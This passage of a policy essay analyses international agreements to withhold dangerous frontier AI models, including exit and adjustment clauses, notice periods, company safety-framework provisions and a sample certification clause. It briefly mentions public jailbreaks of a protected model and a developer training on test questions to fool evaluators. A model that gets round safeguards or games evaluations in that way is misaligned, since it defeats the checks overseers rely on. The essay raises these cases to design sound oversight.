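Under Commey's main assumptions, the best policy is to give defenders exclusive access for 1.72 years and then publish, which scores −1.067 in arbitrary units. Immediate publication with safeguards is a close second at −1.112, followed by permanent withholding at −1.459 and publication with minimal safeguards at −1.955. In Commey's model, safeguards help even though experts can remove them, because they still deter casual misuse.

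Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publication with safeguards was best in 44% of them, defenders first in 31%, permanent withholding in 18% and publication with minimal safeguards in 7%. These shares depend on which combinations Commey chose to include, so they are not probabilities. When the assumptions varied over wider ranges, permanent withholding was best in 32% of combinations, almost as many as publication with safeguards. Permanent withholding also did much better when opportunistic misuse was severe, an assumption that fits biology better than hacking.

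In a simplified version, the choice between publication and permanent withholding depends on a threshold. Let θ be the net cost of publishing if adversaries could never get a substitute, divided by the discounted harm they would do if they had the model from the start. Publication is better once adversaries find substitutes faster than

λ* = ρ · θ/(1 − θ)

If θ is 0.8, publication is better whenever their average wait is less than 8.6 months. If θ is 0.9, the wait has to be less than 3.8 months. So if an outsider needs seven months, publication is better when θ is 0.8 but not when it is 0.9, and nobody has measured θ. If θ is 1 or more, publication is never better, however fast the outsider is.

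In the model, withholding can also be better for other reasons. If defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2, publication adds almost four times as much to adversaries' ability after a year as to defenders'. If the AI model is five times as useful for attack as for defence, publication can help adversaries more even when they find substitutes much faster than defenders do.

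Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, which fits Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 badly. When an outsider publishes weights, both groups can download them on the same day. Withholding an equally capable closed model then delays hardly anyone who has the chips to run the open one, though it still delays access to whatever the closed model does better.

The constant rate is also unrealistic. With an average wait of seven months, it implies a 25% chance that attackers have a substitute within the first two months. A developer that is seven months behind rarely catches up that fast, so the formula probably overstates the risk in the early weeks of defenders' access and understates it around the expected catch-up date.

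Someone other than the developers should settle these questions. Commey notes that a company selling closed access profits from withholding a model whether or not that protects anyone, while a company that publishes a model to win users does not bear the harm from the attacks that follow. Signatories could start by collecting the missing data. For example, Glasswing's members could publish how long each of their 10,000 flaws took to fix, so that μ could be measured rather than assumed.

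## Changing or leaving the agreement when outsiders catch up

Once an outsider publishes a model as capable as the one signatories are withholding, their restraint protects few people, but their companies still lose revenue. Governments will foresee this before they sign, and some will refuse to join without a way out of their obligations. They could ask for a right to leave or for an adjustment clause, which changes signatories' obligations when a stated event occurs.

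An agreement that is too easy to leave will break down. If every signatory can leave within a week, each has to keep its chips and researchers ready to race and watch its rivals for signs that they are about to go. One departure would probably set off others. Easy exit would also give companies a reason to help outsiders catch up. A developer that wanted to escape the limits could let an outsider distil its model, then cite the outsider's progress as proof that the limits no longer work.

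### Ways out in existing treaties

Arms control treaties usually let a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and a statement of the events. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted American and Soviet missile defences, required six months' notice.

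The United States left the missile treaty in 2002 because of outsiders. In a statement that Finke quotes, President George W. Bush argued that the treaty hindered defences against future attacks by terrorists or "rogue" states, none of which had signed it. His argument relied on a prediction, and Russia could object to the withdrawal but not block it. A government that wanted to leave an AI agreement could just as easily predict that an outsider was about to overtake it.

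North Korea used the Non-Proliferation Treaty's withdrawal clause less honestly. It gave notice in March 1993, suspended the notice one day before it took effect, and in January 2003 claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. Many members still don't recognise the withdrawal. An AI agreement could prevent this by restarting the full notice period when a state revives a suspended notice.

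If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention makes leaving difficult. Article 62 allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. Finke suggests that the emergence of a non-signatory with a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories would probably count as such a change. That is doubtful, because everyone who negotiates a frontier AI agreement will foresee this possibility. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to end a treaty on Danube dams partly because the changes it cited were not completely unforeseen. Drafters who want this exit should write it into the treaty.

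A fixed term gives every signatory the same exit date. Finke recommends five years, during which a new organisation would propose tests of whether AI development has become safe enough to raise the compute cap (relaxation conditions). If the signatories could not agree on these conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. But developers who expect the agreement to end will prepare for its end. If the world's chips kept doubling every nine months, there would be about 100 times as many after five years. A developer whose share of them stayed the same could then do 90 days' worth of training in less than a day.

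Good conditions for relaxing the cap are also hard to write. Finke describes a case in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A condition based on the first result would have raised the cap too early. Finke also considers waiting for a period without serious AI incidents, but anyone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident.

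OpenAI called on November 30, 2026 for shared limits on how intelligent AI may be relative to people, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Similarly, these limits would rise as safety measures and human abilities improve, and developers would have to prove that they had adequate safeguards before passing each level.

These conditions let signatories loosen a limit because the danger has fallen. When an outsider catches up, the danger has usually risen, so the reason for loosening a limit has to be that it no longer prevents the harm.

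In a 1936 naval treaty, the United States, Britain and France limited their battleships to 35,000 tons but kept the right to build larger ones if an outsider did. Japan stayed out and refused to say what it was building, so in 1938 the three raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Japan's new battleship *Yamato* turned out to exceed 60,000. The signatories had raised the limit rather than dropping it, but they had to guess the size of Japan's ships. Members of an AI agreement could measure an outsider's published model much more reliably, though not a secret training run.

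### How much notice to require

Finke chooses a notice period by imagining a state outside the agreement that used to be far behind but has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. Signatories need time to leave the agreement and stay ahead of that state. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt data centre takes 12 months, but the fastest completed frontier site took about four, so Finke recommends four months' notice. In a study of 86 international agreements, roughly seven in ten required longer notice.

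The argument works only if the outsider has to build a site first. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs less than 50 megawatts, and Huawei's Horinger site already has more than enough chips for such a run. An outsider that owns or rents a site like that can start immediately. Finke accepts that smaller sites could be quicker to build and that reliable monitoring of outsiders' chips would change the calculation.

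Scher and colleagues would require a state to give 12 months' notice before leaving. The precedents they cite range from 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention to a year in the Outer Space Treaty. They also add a condition that they did not find in earlier treaties. Before leaving, a state would have to send its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to places the agreement's Executive Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it could still face sanctions, sabotage or attack if it worked towards superintelligence.

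Therefore, as intended, a government could not use this exit to race an outsider. But a government determined to race has little reason to hand over its chips first, and would more likely keep them and break the agreement. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. These would work against a government that broke the agreement, but only if the two countries were willing to give each other that power.

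The two notice periods suit different outsiders. The table shows the latest month in which a leader that has halted could give notice and still be free to train before the outsider catches up. The first two rows are for an outsider that progresses at 0.8 of the old frontier pace.

| Outsider | Catches up after | With 4 months' notice | With 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months behind | 5 months | Month 1 | Too late from the start |
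| Seven months behind | 9 months | Month 5 | Too late from the start |
| Six months behind, learning mostly from the leader | 12 months | Month 8 | The first day |

If the leader needs two months to restart its work, each deadline comes two months earlier. The leader would then have to give notice before the agreement began if an outsider were four months behind. A 12-month notice period is reasonable only if signatories plan to stop the outsider rather than stay ahead of it, as Scher and colleagues propose.

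Their draft also lets signatories change the limits without leaving. The head of its technical body could immediately change the compute thresholds, the permitted size of unmonitored clusters and the boundaries of banned research if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the council would initially, and perhaps permanently, consist of the United States and China, so two governments could decide quickly.

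The obvious use of this power is to lower a threshold after someone finds a more efficient way to train. But the text would also allow the official to raise a threshold, and a developer like OpenAI could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under two days, well within the 30 days. Emergency changes should therefore only tighten limits, and any loosening should wait for the council's approval.

### What companies promise if a rival is less careful

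Some companies' safety policies already include clauses about outsiders. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, sorts dangerous abilities into High and Critical levels. A High model needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical one also needs them during development. If another developer releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that ability. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

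Limiting the change to one ability is sensible, since a rival's release of a model that can hack doesn't justify weaker protection against biological weapons. But OpenAI makes every judgment itself, and the provision sets no date or condition for restoring the old safeguards. The requirement to stay safer than the rival is also easy to meet if the rival publishes its model's weights, because almost any safeguard on a closed model is stronger than one that users can remove.

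The provision may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical level. OpenAI was also keeping its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, so it was holding back despite having an escape clause. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra as the company's first Critical model for hacking, still under the existing framework.

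Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had a similar provision. It described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. But a footnote said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy. The July text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit Anthropic to follow the recommendations unilaterally.

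The new policy still requires delays in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or come with a doubling of the pace of AI progress that probably results from automated research:

- **Anthropic clearly leads.** It will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
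- **All competitors with such models have strong safety measures.** It will delay until its own measures are at least as good.

Neither covers a careless competitor close behind, which is what an outsider becomes when it catches up. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it may still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, and in November it used that freedom to postpone its next training run.

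The two companies' policies also treat missing information differently. OpenAI keeps its safeguards until it has confirmed what a rival released. Anthropic has to delay only when it has good evidence about its competitors, and it expects to lack that evidence in many cases. A frontier AI agreement should follow OpenAI on this point, because outsiders are often secretive and Anthropic's rule would not keep a restriction in place when nobody knows what they have built.

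Other developers had related conditions in early 2025. Google DeepMind warned in its February framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The threshold in Meta's framework depended on whether a model would *uniquely* enable a catastrophic attack, so a comparable model from another developer could put Meta's own below the threshold.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's provision drew criticism as soon as it appeared. The main objection to such clauses is that the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. If ten companies each promise to be a little safer than their worst rival, an eleventh with no safeguards releases all ten from most of their duties.

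The reply is that companies abandon promises to hold back alone when keeping them hurts their business. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic adds that if only careful developers stop, those with the weakest protections will set the pace.

Anthropic's reversal supports the reply, but it also damaged trust in the company. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the matter closely believe that Anthropic broke its commitments, and some now consider every laboratory's safety promises worthless. Anthropic also acted early, since it concedes in its policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others race ahead without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". The old footnote described an event that could justify weaker safeguards,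 but Anthropic rewrote the whole policy instead of showing that the event had happened. Setting conditions in advance is therefore not enough if each company decides alone when they apply and can replace them at will.

### A sample adjustment clause

Take the earlier hypothetical agreement, whose signatories wait six months before releasing any model that can reliably break into company networks. Its adjustment clause might read:

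1. **Trigger.** This clause applies when a non-signatory makes a model with that ability available to the public. Announcements, forecasts and rumours about unreleased models do not count.
2. **Certification.** Three testing institutes, one American, one Chinese and one from a state allied with neither, test the model within 21 days. Each uses its own private tasks and puts in as much effort as it would with a signatory's model. Two of the three must confirm the ability.
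3. **What loosens.** Signatories' companies may end the waiting period early for models that are no better at hacking than the certified one. They may sell access but may not publish weights.
4. **What never loosens.** Companies must continue to test models before release, monitor customers, protect weights from theft, report incidents and admit inspectors. Limits on other dangerous abilities stay in force.
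5. **Return.** The full waiting period returns after 60 days unless two institutes renew the certificate, and immediately if two withdraw it. Companies then have a week to suspend access to any model that has not completed its wait.
6. **Abuse.** A company that helped the outsider build the model may not use this clause.

Suppose the outsider is four months behind. The leading signatory finishes its model on day 0 and may normally release it on day 183. The outsider publishes a matching model on about day 122, and the institutes certify it by day 143. The signatory can then start selling 40 days early, provided it tested its own model while it waited. Defenders still have four months to prepare, so the agreement achieves two thirds of its purpose without the outsider. The signatory's next, stronger model must wait the full six months, because the certificate covers only models at the outsider's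 level.

If certification took the institutes more than 61 days, the waiting period would end first and the clause would be useless. CAISI's record of one to three weeks is fast enough, but an outsider that sells only a hosted service could block the testers' accounts or limit what they can try. Signatories might then suspect that the model was dangerous but be unable to prove it. Their companies would still have to wait, and would press their governments to leave the agreement.

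A false alarm would let companies sell a dangerous model while attackers had nothing like it. Suppose each institute wrongly confirms one harmless model in 20 and correctly confirms nine dangerous ones in ten. If outsiders release 12 harmless models a year that come close enough to need testing, the choice of voting rule matters a great deal:

| Who must confirm | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Chance of confirming a dangerous model |
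|---|---|---|
| One institute, working alone | 46% | 90% |
| Both of two | 3% | 81% |
| Two of three | 8% | 97% |

These figures assume that the institutes err independently. If all three used the same questions, a developer that had trained its model on them could fool all three, so the clause requires separate private tasks. Institutes might also face pressure from companies that want to start selling. A false alarm would still do limited harm, because a company can suspend a service within a week. It could not take back published weights, so the clause never permits publication before the waiting period ends.

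The clause cannot make up for leaving a close competitor out of the agreement. If the outsider were only one month behind, the institutes could certify its model by day 51, and a six-month delay would shrink to less than two months. Signatories would do better to include that developer before they start.

A compute cap would need a different clause, because its signatories want to stop certain models from existing, and an outsider that releases one has already trained it. If signatories let themselves train up to the same level, they would create more of the models they had agreed to prevent, and withdrawing a mistaken certificate would not undo the training. They could safely tighten the cap in an emergency and act against the outsider. A government that feared being overtaken more than it feared the models would still want to leave, and on the figures above it might have to decide within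 a month.
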